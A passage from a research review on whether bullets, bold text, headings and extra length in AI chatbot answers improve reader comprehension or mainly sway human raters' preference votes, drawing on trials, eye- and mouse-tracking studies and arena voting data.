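Formatting clearly helped people who could take their time. Its effects were slightly larger when people couldn't control the pace of the material, as expected if it mainly helps readers who are short of time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Formatting could still help hurried readers more, since a set pace isn't always a fast one.

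People also spent longer on signalled material (*g* = 0.30), which doesn't fit well with the idea that formatting saves readers time. Some of the improvement in memory may have come from the extra study time.

The meta-analysis found no sign that beginners gain more than people who already know the subject. Richter, Scheiter and Eitel had earlier concluded that beginners do gain more, but their *Data for meta-analysis* covers 27 studies of cues that link text to pictures, so it has less bearing on text-only answers.

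Results from individual experiments vary more than the averages suggest. In *The effect of signaling in dependence on the extraneous cognitive load* (2020), Beege, Nebel and colleagues gave 138 university students a text about how tsunamis form. Students whose text had colour cues did better on transfer questions than those whose text had none. But *A meta-analysis of signaling principle in multimedia learning environments* (2020) notes that other studies found no improvement.

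Formatting in AI answers may improve understanding less than the signals in these experiments do, for two reasons. First, researchers who design the experiments know which points matter and put the signals there, which raises scores if the test asks about those points. Second, a model may emphasise less important phrases, which could draw attention away from what the reader needs.

Researchers also use "signalling" to mean more than formatting. QIC-WD's *Signaling in Training*, an overview for people who train child welfare workers, counts summaries and overviews as signals alongside bold text and headings. A summary adds words and repeats the main points, so it could help people remember them even in plain text. If the average includes studies of summaries, it overstates the effect of layout alone.

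### Tables of medical facts

The cleanest evidence comes from *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020), a trial of 2,305 UK residents recruited through the polling company YouGov. Each person read about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older adults. Half saw the benefits and harms in a small table called a *fact box*, and half saw the same information in prose. The team had its plan approved before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Most earlier experiments, all of which favoured fact boxes, had compared them with texts that contained different information.

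People then answered 12 questions with the table or text still on the screen. One question was how many of 100 children who took antibiotics had a ruptured eardrum. People with the table got 79.6% of the questions right, compared with 69.7% for people with prose. The standard deviation was about 25 points, so the 9.9-point difference is an effect size of about 0.39. By the formula above, a table reader would outscore a prose reader about 61% of the time.

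The table raised scores by about 1.2 questions out of 12. The gain appeared for both medical topics and at all levels of education, and it may have been largest for people who were worst with numbers.

Because the information stayed on the screen, the questions partly tested how well people could look things up. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) found this problem in its pilot studies and shortened its texts, because a long text that stays in view can turn a comprehension test into a search task. Looking things up is much of what people do with an AI answer, so the result is still useful evidence about practical benefit, but it doesn't show that table readers understood the medicine more deeply.

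The follow-up supports this reading. About six weeks later, 1,666 of the participants took the same test from memory. Table readers got 29.8% right and prose readers 27.7%, a difference of a quarter of a question. When the same people saw the information again, the gap returned to 12 points. So the table helped mainly while people had it in front of them. But the memory test was very hard, and almost nobody recalled an exact number, which left little room for a difference.

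Participants found the table more engaging than the prose, rating it 3.70 on a five-point scale compared with 3.45. The engagement score included how much they liked the presentation, so here the format people liked better also helped them more.

But table readers hardly seem to have noticed that the table helped them. They felt no better informed than prose readers, and similar numbers in each group complained in comments that the evidence was hard to read (116 with the table, 104 with prose). Each person saw only one version, so they couldn't compare the two as a rater does. Still, asking people whether an answer informed them well could miss a real improvement in what they can learn from it.

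Other studies of tables are less encouraging. Abukmail, Bakhit and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, reviewed trials of ways to tell people how a disease is likely to develop. Three compared a table with prose:

| Topic | Correct with table | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Ear infection | 85% | 72% |
| Prostate cancer | 61% | 64% |
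| Breast cancer | 60% | 61% |

The ear-infection result isn't new evidence, because it is half of the trial by Brick and colleagues, scored only on the questions about numbers. Both cancer results come from a single article published in 2015. So the evidence is roughly one trial that favored tables and one article that found no difference. The trial by Brick and colleagues deserves more weight because it was the largest of the 11 studies in the review. But the cancer results suggest that putting numbers in a table doesn't always help. A table would have helped little if the prose was already easy to search.

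The review also includes a study of 420 men who saw information about prostate cancer in one of eight types of graph or chart. They liked bar graphs best and expected to understand them best. They gave the lowest ratings to pictographs, which show risks as rows of small figures. Yet 89% of answers were correct with pictographs and 87% with bar graphs, and preference was not significantly related to comprehension. Balepur and colleagues found similar results with step-by-step plans.

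A recent trial outside medicine found a small benefit from a compact layout. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) tested several formats of a company's privacy policy on 597 people. A version modelled on a food nutrition label raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over one that unfolded as people scrolled. No other format reliably beat the scrolling version. The nutrition label also made readers more confident in their answers.

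### A story instead of bullet points

A trial comparing a story with a bulleted list gave a different result. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (Freeman, Tanase and colleagues, 2024) compared two accounts of an invented drug for an invented disease. One was a bulleted list laid out like a regulator's summary. The other was a journalist's story about looking into the drug for a friend who had the disease. The two were similar in length and reading difficulty.

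After the team excluded people who failed an attention check, 1,309 participants remained. Story readers answered 5.80 of 10 memory questions correctly, and bullet readers answered 5.55. The effect size was 0.11, so a story reader would outscore a bullet reader about 53% of the time. The groups scored almost the same (3.06 and 3.01) on five more questions, which they answered with the text back on the screen.

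Bullets didn't even help people look things up, the task where tables did best in the trial by Brick and colleagues. One difference is that a table lines up matching figures, such as the number of ruptured eardrums with and without antibiotics, while bullets only break a text into pieces. Freeman and colleagues also suggest that some participants didn't make the effort to go back through the text, which would hide any advantage of either version.

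The bulleted list seemed quicker to read. People spent an average of 2.31 minutes on it, compared with 3.63 minutes on the story, and got almost as much out of it, so someone in a hurry might reasonably prefer it. But reading times varied widely, and a few very slow readers may have inflated the story's average. The story readers also felt they understood the text better, although their comprehension scores were no higher.

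A chatbot wouldn't normally answer a question about a drug with a story about a friend, so the trial isn't a direct test of bullets against ordinary prose. The story had characters and a sequence of events, which may make it easier to remember than a plain paragraph. Still, the trial challenges the idea that bullets always make information easier to understand than the alternative.

The study also shows how hard it is to change format without changing content. The bulleted version mentioned a "significant difference in the risk of blindness", while the story listed blindness among the serious side effects. Story readers saw the drug as riskier and were less willing to approve it. The researchers suspect that some bullet readers didn't realise the drug could cause blindness. But their memory test doesn't fit that explanation well, because more story readers (34.4%) than bullet readers (27.5%)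 said the trials had reported no blindness. A model that turns a paragraph into bullets usually rewords it too, and the new wording may matter more than the format.

### Trials with AI-generated text

No published trial appears to have changed only the formatting of a chatbot's answer and then tested what readers understood. This is surprising because developers collect many comparisons of chatbot answers, and software can easily remove bold text.

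The closest test of this question is a master's thesis, *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer* (Profeti and Pinzauti, 2026). In its experiment, people read short articles with AI-generated summaries, written either as a single connected paragraph or as separate bullets. The summaries helped people recognise correct answers, but not recall the material without prompts.

Bullets made people more likely to accept false statements, with an odds ratio of 5.93. If paragraph readers accepted a false statement 10% of the time, bullet readers would accept it about 40% of the time. Profeti and Pinzauti suggest that readers find it harder to keep track of where information came from when they read it in fragments. That would be a serious drawback, because a reader could remember the bullets and still believe something that wasn't in the article.

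The experiment had only 36 participants, though, and some of them saw no summary. An estimate this large from so few people could easily shrink in a bigger study. The experiment also tested summaries that people read alongside an article, whereas chatbot users often read only the chatbot's answer.

*JudgmentLens* (2026) tested an AI tool that reorganises a court judgment to set out its process and logic, and links each point to its source. People scored 8.81 out of 10 on comprehension with the tool and 7.75 with the original PDF, but the interval for the difference (−0.11 to 2.24) includes zero. The tool also shortened the text. Participants gave more credit to the organisation than to the shortening, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

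*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) showed people the reasoning of several language models as a graph, as separate attempts with a vote count, or as a debate. Comprehension did not differ significantly (82%, 82% and 79%, respectively). But people rated the graph as taking less effort than the vote count, by 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

These formats differed in content as well as layout, and the study was small. Still, the result suggests that a layout can be worth having even if it doesn't raise anyone's score.

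### Repeated questions in real conversations

Another approach is to look for signs of confusion in people's own chats. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money or health that US users of ChatGPT and Gemini had agreed to share. They used software to flag when users repeated or rephrased an earlier request, and when they said an answer was confusing or asked the chatbot to explain what it meant.

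The researchers counted the headings, list items, bold phrases and formatting emojis per 30 words of each answer. In conversations about finance, each extra element per 30 words was associated with 10% higher odds of a repeated request, but had no clear association with requests to explain a confusing answer. In conversations about health, each extra element was associated with 12% higher odds of a repeated request and 22% lower odds of a request to explain a confusing answer.

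One extra formatting element per 30 words is a big difference, equal to ten more bullets or bold phrases in a 300-word answer. If 10% of users repeated a request before, 10% higher odds would raise that to only about 11%. The choice of chatbot mattered far more, since the odds of a repeated request were about four times as high with Gemini as with ChatGPT.

These results don't show that formatting causes or prevents confusion, because the answers also differed in content. A difficult question may lead to both a heavily formatted answer and a second attempt at asking. Repetition is also only a rough sign of confusion, since the software could flag someone who simply asks about the fees of one fund and then those of another. Explicit complaints are more convincing, so the health result gives some support to the view that formatting helps.

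The user's task predicted difficulty better than any single feature of the answer. In finance, users trying to learn about a subject had about 2.6 times the odds of asking for an explanation, while those who wanted a simple fact had 25% lower odds. Features of the answer also interacted. Longer finance answers were associated with less confusion when they contained little information per word, but with more confusion when they were dense. Wang and colleagues conclude that how easy an answer is to understand depends on the fit between the user, the task and the answer, so no rule about formatting or length works in every case.

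Their evidence about the task and the answer is stronger than their evidence about the user. They did not measure what people already knew, and they warn against treating the style of someone's messages as a sign of ability. But the conclusion agrees with the experiments, where the benefit of structure also depended heavily on what people had to do with the text.

### From learning materials to chatbot answers

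The evidence for formatting is strongest when a reader must find or compare separate facts, as in a table of risks with and without a treatment. A table comparing three phones would serve the same purpose. Headings and bold words also help people remember explanatory text. The evidence is much weaker for mathematics, where such signals had no measurable effect, and for information that forms a sequence of events, where bullets worked no better than a story and were slightly worse for memory. The same may be true of advice with many conditions, such as whether to repair an old boiler, but none of these experiments tested that kind of advice, or short instructions like those for the kettle.

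Among AI answers, long explanations most resemble learning materials. Someone who asks how mortgages work may get several hundred words on an unfamiliar subject, and headings could help them much as they help a student. Formatting may help less in a reply to a narrow question, because the model has already picked out the relevant facts, which is part of what headings and other signals do for a textbook reader.

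Students in these experiments also usually knew that they had to learn the material, whereas many users want to use an answer and then forget it. For those users, it matters more that formatting helps them find the right line than that it helps them remember the answer. The trial by Brick and colleagues is therefore a better guide for them than the meta-analysis, although the meta-analysis covers far more studies.

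The right amount of formatting is harder to judge, and the amount used grew quickly in Caoui's arena data. QIC-WD warns that too many signals can become a burden, but *Is it not too redundant?* reports an experiment with five levels of signalling in which people felt less strain the more signals they had. That experiment used a video tutorial rather than text. Most of the experiments compare some structure with none, so they don't show whether a dozen more bold phrases would help an answer that already has a few. Arena voters often choose between two answers that both have headings and bold text.

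## Whether the preference depends on how closely raters read

If raters prefer formatting because they read inattentively, those who read every sentence should prefer it less than those who skim. Close readers should still prefer it if it helps them or if they assume a tidy answer is a good one. Votes don't record how closely anyone read, so a few research teams have tracked people's eyes or mouse movements while they compared AI answers.

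### What raters read before they choose

The most precise measurements come from *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study in which 24 people judged AI answers while an eye tracker recorded 60 times a second where they were looking. The prompts and answers came from OASST1, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. Each participant judged 30 pairs, reading and rating the two answers one at a time and then picking the better one.

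The participants' eyes stopped on only about half of the words, even though the conditions were good for careful reading. All the participants had at least a master's degree from an institution that taught in English, the answers averaged only 58 words, and people could skip prompts on subjects they didn't know.

They may still have read each answer in full, because eyes move across a line in jumps and a practised reader takes in short or predictable words without looking straight at them. Somebody could follow the kettle instructions without stopping on "the" or "with". No fixed share of words separates reading from skimming, so the figure is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of carelessness.

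The participants spent slightly longer per word on the worse answer in each pair. But the worse answers were also shorter, which may have left more attention for each word. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also used the original collection's ratings, not their participants' own choices, to determine which answer was worse, so the comparison doesn't link how anyone read to which answer that person preferred.

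de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, did make that link, and with many more people. They recruited 300 workers on Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and paid each of them $3 to complete a tutorial and compare ten pairs of answers. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, which came from Anthropic's early data on helpfulness. The software blurred all the text, and participants had to move the mouse over it to read it, so the mouse left a trace of what they had read. The team named the dataset PreferRead.

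On average, participants paused on 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of the words in the prompts. They skipped few words near the start of an answer and more and more towards the end. They also skipped more of the answer they rejected than of the one they chose, which suggests that many had decided partway through. In 54% of comparisons they reread part of the text, most often in the answer they were about to pick.

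Formatted answers could have an advantage when raters stop reading early. The last step in the kettle instructions is to boil fresh water and throw it out. A rater who stops two thirds of the way through the plain paragraph will miss this step, but in the bulleted version the bold words "Boil fresh water" stand out at the bottom. The rater could then prefer the bulleted answer because it seems to cover more. The bullets would also help an end user who stops early notice the last step.

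The additional facts in a long answer may well come late in the text, where raters are most likely to skip. Some raters may therefore give a long answer credit for material they haven't read.

### Agreement is a poor test of skimming

Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words in a comparison, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of the ratings.

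That conclusion depends on treating agreement as a sign of quality, and skimmers can agree because they use the same shortcut. Suppose two answers are equally good and one has bullets. Two careful raters who see no difference and pick at random will agree half the time. Two skimmers who each choose the bullets 90% of the time will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so they would look more reliable by this measure.

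PreferRead can't show whether this happens, because it didn't measure formatting. The blur also hid much of what a skimmer would normally use. Participants could still see which answer was longer, but would have had trouble spotting a bold phrase before the mouse reached it. After each choice, they selected a reason from "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" and "other". Someone who preferred an answer for its layout would probably have selected "more helpful".

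Other parts of the reading record did vary with agreement. Raters who went back over the text agreed more often, while those who went back and forth between the two answers or read more slowly agreed less often. Slow reading may therefore be a sign of a hard choice as well as of care. This makes it hard to identify hurried raters from timing alone, since a fast vote could come from a rater who wasn't paying attention or from one who had an easy pair.

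### Some raters finish and some barely start

The third dataset, IFLLM, comes from people at their own computers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to estimate where 59 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers were looking, and recorded their mouse movements. The workers picked topics they wanted to know more about, asked at least three questions on each and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. They saw one answer at a time in 641 tasks, and in the other 695 they chose between two models' answers shown side by side.

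These workers were more like end users than the participants in the other two studies were, because they wrote their own questions. But they had to choose from a list of topics, and they were paid.

Some workers read steadily to the end of an answer, some read up to a point and then turned back, and some barely read it at all. They tended to reach the end of short answers quickly and look over them again, but spent more of their time near the top of long ones.

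How closely such workers read probably varies more than the published data suggest. Chang and colleagues began with 83 people, and 39 fell below the team's minimum for how much they had looked at the answers. After checking for weak written summaries of the conversations, the team removed 24 workers. This kind of screening also removes the people most likely to judge an answer by its look, so the remaining data may understate how much inattention matters. However, some of the low figures may have come from bad webcam data, a known problem. De Langis and colleagues used the mouse instead because they consider webcams too imprecise to follow the small eye movements of reading.

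How people read the answers helped predict which one they chose. Models given only the text of the question and the two answers predicted the choice correctly about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model that also used the gaze and mouse records reached 64%. The further someone had read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it.

Workers may have kept reading because they already liked the answer, or they may have come to like it because they found more in it as they read. If reading further often makes people like an answer more, anything that keeps them reading will win votes. Headings might keep people reading, while a very long answer might make them stop.

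### The random bullet instruction

In IFLLM, the software also randomly added an instruction for the models to reply in bullet points, because Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether an answer's structure affects how people look at it. When they later modeled workers' choices, information about this instruction either went unused or made the predictions worse, so they left it out.

This is only weak evidence that bullets don't matter. The names of the AI models that wrote the answers and the identities of the busiest workers didn't help the same model predict choices either, though people's choices surely depend to some extent on who is choosing and which model wrote the answer. The workers knew little about the topics and the answers had few obvious errors, so the choices were hard to predict from anything in the text.

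The dataset is also small. If bullets made no difference, the share of 695 votes going to the bulleted answer would still vary by chance, typically by up to 3.7 percentage points from 50%. If only half of the pairs contrasted bullets with no bullets, the margin would be 5.3 points. On Compar:IA, a lead of one standard deviation in bold text corresponds to winning between 52.6% and 54.3% of votes, depending on which other variables the formula includes. IFLLM could easily be too small to detect a preference of that size.

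The bullet instruction also couldn't help predict which answer would win if both models in a pair received it, because both answers would then have bullets. Chang and colleagues describe the feature only as whether the prompt included a bullet instruction, and don't say whether one model could receive it without the other. Models also use bullets without being asked to, so an answer written without the instruction may still have them.

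Even if the instruction did apply to one side at a time, the model's inputs already included detailed records of where people looked. If bullets keep workers reading, and people choose the answer they read further into, the reading record would account for the choice. Knowing about the bullets would then not improve the prediction, even though they had influenced the choice. To find the effect of the instruction, researchers would have to compare the votes with and without it before adjusting for reading behaviour.

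So IFLLM provides little more than evidence against a very large preference for bullets among these workers, and it doesn't provide even that if both sides always got the same instruction.

### How closely end users read

Skimming by raters would matter less if end users also skimmed AI answers. The traditional evidence that people skim online comes from web pages. Nielsen found that 79% of test users scanned new pages, and later eye-tracking studies have mostly supported this. He later estimated that people read at most 28% of the words on a page, and more likely 20%. That estimate used browsing records from experienced web users, whom he expected to be fairly representative.

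These figures may not apply to AI answers, because how closely people read depends on how much they need the information and what they are looking for.

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, are a closer comparison. Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews* describes recordings of 70 people in the United States thinking aloud as they did eight search tasks, six of which produced an overview. Among people who looked at the overview for at least five seconds, the median scroll depth was 30% of the way to the bottom of the box. The researchers judged that 86% of participants "skimmed quickly".

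These results call for caution. Growth Memo also gives an average scroll depth of 75%, but if the median is 30%, the average can't exceed 65%, because half of the values are at most 30% and the rest are at most 100%. Growth Memo is a newsletter about search marketing, and the study's sponsors sell services to companies that want to appear in search results and AI answers. Goodwin, in *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews*, adds that the sample is too small for broad conclusions. His headline also treats scrolling as reading, but someone can scroll past text without reading it, or read what is on the screen without scrolling.

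The differences between tasks are more plausible. Average scroll depth was 52% for a health question and 34% for a search for promotional codes. People probably read further when a wrong answer could hurt them. If so, a hurried rater is a worse stand-in for someone with a medical question than for someone who wants a rental car discount.

A laboratory study suggests that people read AI text fairly closely. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people ten search tasks each, with no time limit, and showed them copies of Google result pages with an AI Overview at the top. On average, participants spent 27.3 seconds looking at the overview and 14.8 seconds on the ordinary links, although the links contained almost three times as many words.

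The researchers also divided viewing time by the number of words. On average, participants spent 170 milliseconds per word on overviews, 100 on the first link and 34 on all the links together. Reading at 250 words a minute takes 240 milliseconds per word. So the average participant spent about 70% of the time needed to read the whole overview once at that speed, and about 14% of the time needed to read all the links. Participants varied a lot, and some must have read much less of the overview than the average participant did.

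The overviews got some of the attention because they were at the top of the results page, where people look most. But in an earlier study with advertisements at the top, the first ordinary result got more attention than the advertisements. Allawati and colleagues therefore suspect that people looked at the overviews partly because they were interested in them.

When asked how trustworthy the overviews were, nearly all the participants who trusted them mentioned convenience. One liked that the information was "listed in points". Convenience isn't a reason to believe a claim, so these participants may have let ease of use affect their judgement of accuracy, or they may have just answered a slightly different question from the one they were asked.

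### Comparing raters with users

In PreferRead, raters spent between 315 and 338 milliseconds per word on the answers, almost twice as long as searchers spent on AI Overviews. The real difference is probably smaller, because the blur slows people down, and some participants in a pilot study complained about it. Having to compare two texts also gives raters a reason to reread. Still, these experiments provide no evidence that raters read AI answers less closely than users do.

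The raters in these experiments may not be typical. They knew their eye or mouse movements were being recorded. The two crowdsourced studies accepted only workers with good approval records or a similar qualification. IFLLM required its raters to stay for at least 90 seconds, whereas some paid rating jobs set a maximum time instead. Data collected this way don't include anyone like an arena visitor who clicks on an answer after a few seconds.

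A user can stop reading once they find the fact they wanted, but a rater who stops early is judging an answer they haven't finished. De Langis and colleagues suggest encouraging raters to finish by asking them a question about the later part of each answer. This might improve judgements of accuracy, but it would also make raters read answers to the end, which many users don't do.

None of the three datasets shows whether the people who read least were the ones who preferred formatting. PreferRead and OASST-ETC didn't compare formatted answers with plain ones, and IFLLM used its bullet instruction only to try to predict votes.

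### Votes after one question and after several

Compar:IA, the French arena, offers a less direct comparison. Visitors can vote after one question or keep talking to both models first. Of the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues used in their formatting analysis, 11.3% came after two or more questions. These voters had seen more answers from each model, though nobody measured how closely they had read them.

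The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it leads by one standard deviation in one feature and the other features are held constant. When someone voted after several questions, the researchers counted the text of all the answers up to that point.

| Feature | One question | Several questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headings | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
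| Variety of vocabulary | +16.2% | +13.7% |

Between equal models, the figures for bold give the answer with more bold a 53.7% chance of winning after one question and a 50.8% chance after several. The drops for bold and headings are statistically clear, but those for length and vocabulary could be chance. This is one of the better reasons to treat formatting and length separately, since whatever weakens the association with bold doesn't seem to weaken the association with length much.

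Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headings may act as cues that matter most when voters have little else to judge by. After several questions, voters have also seen how well each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. On this account, voters infer quality from appearance until they have better evidence. A simple version of the view that formatting is useful fits less well, because bold text should help a reader find the main point in a third answer as much as in the first. But follow-up answers may be narrower, with less to search through.

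The association with bold is weaker among voters who have read several pairs of answers than among those who have read one. If the extra reading had tired them, they should rely more on what they can see at a glance, and the association should be stronger. However, visitors who get tired can vote or leave, so those who continue may be the ones with the most energy.

Lists and emojis don't follow the same pattern as bold. When the formula included only formatting, the figure for lists hardly changed, from +9.0% after one question to +7.8% after several, and the figure for emojis rose from +2.4% to +6.0%. Since emojis are largely a matter of appearance, this rise suggests that voters who had seen more didn't simply stop caring about appearance.

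### Why the comparison isn't causal

Visitors decide for themselves whether to ask a second question, so the two groups of voters may have differed from the start. Suppose 800 visitors come only to compare models. They all vote after one question and choose the answer with more bold 54% of the time. Another 200 have a problem they want to solve and don't care about bold, so their votes split evenly. Half of these 200 vote after one question and half continue. The answer with more bold would then win 53.6% of the votes after one question and 50% of the votes after several. These figures are close to the real ones, even though the extra conversation in this example didn't change anyone's mind.

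The first pair of answers could also affect which visitors continue. If one answer is clearly laid out and settles the question, the visitor may vote for it and leave. If neither answer stands out, the visitor has a reason to ask something else. Votes cast after one question would then include more of the cases in which formatting had helped than votes cast after several.

Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Zilinskas and colleagues allowed the effect of formatting to vary by subject, the drop for bold stayed the same. But people can ask about the same subject for very different reasons, and the data don't include how much they needed the answer.

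The way the study counts formatting may also contribute. A difference of ten bold phrases is easy to see in a single answer. Spread over four answers, it is two or three phrases per answer, and a voter might not notice it. The formula treats both cases as equal, so the estimate for bold could shrink even if voters' tastes didn't change. This problem should also affect the estimate for length, which fell by much less, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

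The randomised trial that Zilinskas and colleagues call for could avoid these problems by covering both short and long conversations. If formatting matters mainly as a cue for people who have little other information to judge by, it should change more votes after one question than after several. The researchers also want to record scrolling and viewing time, with visitors' consent. These data would show whether formatting changes what people read or only which answer they choose.

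### What counts as evidence of fatigue

If fatigue caused the preference for formatting, the preference should be weak in a rater's first few comparisons. Showdown is a useful test because most of its users did little rating. Scale AI reports that about 60% of users made three comparisons or fewer, and that 95.3% of comparisons came from users with fewer than 20 in their whole history. The second figure is more informative because busier users contribute more votes each.

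If fatigue sets in at the twentieth comparison, it can affect only the users who got that far, and they cast just 4.7% of the votes. Even if all their votes, including their first 19, went to the more formatted answer and everyone else's votes split evenly, the more formatted answer would win only a little over 52% of the time. Scale AI describes the preference for well-formatted answers as strong, so fatigue of this kind explains it poorly.

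Fatigue that began after four or five comparisons could affect more of the votes. But the application offers comparisons only now and then, during ordinary conversations, so few users would have made many in a row. Some may have been tired for other reasons, such as a long day at work or a long conversation with the model, but users who never vote would get tired for those reasons too.

None of this rules out skimming, which can happen on the first comparison as easily as on the tenth.

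Compar:IA can't be used for a similar test, because its published data don't identify which votes came from the same person. The reading datasets could allow one. PreferRead's participants saw their ten pairs in random order, so researchers could check whether people read less by the last pair, though ten pairs is a very short shift. In IFLLM, 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, averaging about 40 each. If the bullet instruction sometimes applied to only one of the two answers, researchers could also use IFLLM's data to check whether workers chose bullets more often as they went on. Neither team reports results by the order in which people did the tasks.

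### Slower raters and longer answers

None of these studies of reading varied how much time raters had. Wu and Aji's experiment with deliberate errors comes closer, because its expert raters worked more slowly than its crowd raters. But the experts may also have been better educated, and the experiment tested length, not formatting.

The long correct answers led the short correct ones by 133 points in the experts' ratings and by 121 points in the crowd's. If hurry caused the preference for longer answers, the lead should have been smaller among the experts.

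## Whether longer answers are more useful or only look so

Wu and Aji's slower, more careful raters may have been right to prefer longer answers, since extra text can contain information readers need. But it can also be padding that makes an answer look thorough.

The research that found bullets help readers also found that shorter text does, so it can't settle whether longer answers are more useful. In the 1997 test of a Nebraska website, the concise version, with about half the words of the original, scored 58% higher for usability than the original, while the bulleted version scored 47% higher. Nielsen therefore advises web writers to use subheadings, bulleted lists and highlighted keywords, and to cut the usual word count by half or more.

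But the concise version also left out some information. Its sample paragraph names the same six attractions as the original but omits how many people visited each one. A tourist may not miss the numbers, but anyone who wanted to know how popular Carhenge was would have to look elsewhere. The original was also written like an advertisement, so many of its words were unnecessary. The result is good evidence against padding, but it doesn't show that an AI answer full of relevant facts would be better at half the length.

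### The same answer at 80 and 240 words

Suppose a model answers the kettle question in 80 words:

> Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts white vinegar and water. Bring it to the boil, switch it off and let it stand for an hour. Pour the liquid away and rinse the kettle well. If any scale remains, repeat the treatment, or unplug the kettle before reaching inside and rub the scale off with a soft cloth. Then boil a full kettle of fresh water and throw it out to remove the vinegar taste.

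Another model gives the same 80 words and then adds 160 more:

> If you have no vinegar, you can dissolve two tablespoons of citric acid in a litre of water and use that instead. Whichever you choose, never add bleach to it, because the mixture gives off poisonous gas. It is also worth checking the manual before you start, since some manufacturers advise against using vinegar in their kettles. If you live in an area with hard water, you may find that you need to descale the kettle about once a month.
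>
> Limescale is a common problem that affects many households, and it can be frustrating to deal with. Fortunately, with a little patience and a few simple ingredients, you can keep your kettle looking and working its best. Regular cleaning makes a real difference, so it is a good idea to build it into your routine. By following the steps above, you will be able to enjoy clean, fresh-tasting water and a better cup of tea every time you boil water.

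The 80-word answer makes six points. The next 80 words add four: citric acid also works, bleach is dangerous, some manuals rule out vinegar, and kettles used with hard water need descaling about once a month. The last 80 words add nothing useful for cleaning a kettle. So the longer answer is three times as long and makes ten points instead of six.

A rater who chooses the longer answer has a good reason. The warning about bleach could matter more than the other nine points combined, and someone without vinegar needs to know about citric acid. The short answer may be better for a person who already has vinegar ready.

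Half of the added words did not make the answer more helpful, but they were still part of the answer that won. Researchers could test whether raters reward padding by showing them the 240-word answer beside a version that stops at 160 words. Raters who care only about the facts should have no reason to prefer the longer one.

### The size and shape of the preference

Voters tend to favour longer answers. On Showdown, where people vote during their own conversations, Scale AI found that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If it makes no difference which side of the screen an answer is on, the remaining 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of those that had a winner.

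That is a strong preference, but 2,000 tokens is a large difference, roughly 1,500 English words and nearly three times the length of the median answer on Compar:IA. If every extra token had the same effect on the odds, an answer 100 tokens longer than its rival would win only about 51.5% of the votes with a winner. These win rates are also not adjusted for model quality, so part of the preference may come from better models writing longer answers.

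On Compar:IA, extra length was linked to a larger advantage among short answers than among long ones. Zilinskas and colleagues compared votes on answers above and below the median length of 691 tokens, adjusting for the models, formatting and language. Among the shorter answers, being one standard deviation longer than the rival answer went with 44.6% higher odds of winning. Among the longer ones, it went with 6.3% higher odds. Between equal models, the longer answer would therefore have a 59% chance of winning in the shorter group and a 51.5% chance in the longer group.

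We would expect this levelling off if extra length first adds content and then padding. A very short answer to a practical question probably leaves out something important. By 700 tokens, a model has usually covered the main points, and another 200 tokens may add minor exceptions or a closing summary. In the kettle example, a voter who counts useful points would see a clear gain from 80 to 160 words but none from 160 to 240.

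Variety of vocabulary followed the opposite pattern. It was associated with 4.5% higher odds of being preferred among shorter answers and 16.5% higher odds among longer ones. People comparing two long answers may therefore pay more attention to what the text contains than to its length, though vocabulary variety is only a rough sign of content.

The levelling off could also happen if voters went entirely by appearance. An answer of 200 words looks much longer than one of 100, but few people would notice the difference between 1,000 and 1,100. Chatbot Arena's formula treats length in a similar way, dividing the difference between two answers' lengths by their combined length. Voters may also stop reading before the end of a long answer, so useful facts near the end win no votes. Some of the shortest answers are presumably refusals, which tend to lose whatever their length.

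The shape of the curve is compatible with voters rewarding content, but doesn't establish that they do. It is clearer evidence against the idea that adding words always wins votes at the same rate. The overall estimate for length on Compar:IA is also rather unstable, falling from 8.3% to 5.0% when the researchers used only randomly chosen pairs of models.

PRISM's answers were much shorter, with a median of 57 words. Length had the largest association with ratings there, as the account above would predict, since these answers often had room for more content. Chen and colleagues also found that the association was stronger when the participant's prompt was longer and when the topic was controversial. A long prompt often asks for several things, and a controversial topic has more than one side to cover, so in both cases a longer answer can include more useful content.

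In later turns of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers that the same model had written to the same prompt. The longer answer still tended to score higher, but scores rose by 1.84 points out of 100 for each standard deviation of length, compared with 5.56 in the first turn. Differences between models can't explain the 1.84 points, though the longer answer may have been more complete.

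### Separating information from length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to find out what makes longer answers win. They mainly studied AI judges, which are language models that developers use in place of human raters. The judge was GPT-4, which had also written most of the answers. The researchers proposed that a judge's view of an answer's quality has two parts:

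quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers whatever makes an answer trustworthy regardless of its length, such as being correct, consistent and free of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers estimated it with conditional entropy, which measures how much the text adds once the question is known. On this account, longer answers win comparisons because they usually contain more information.

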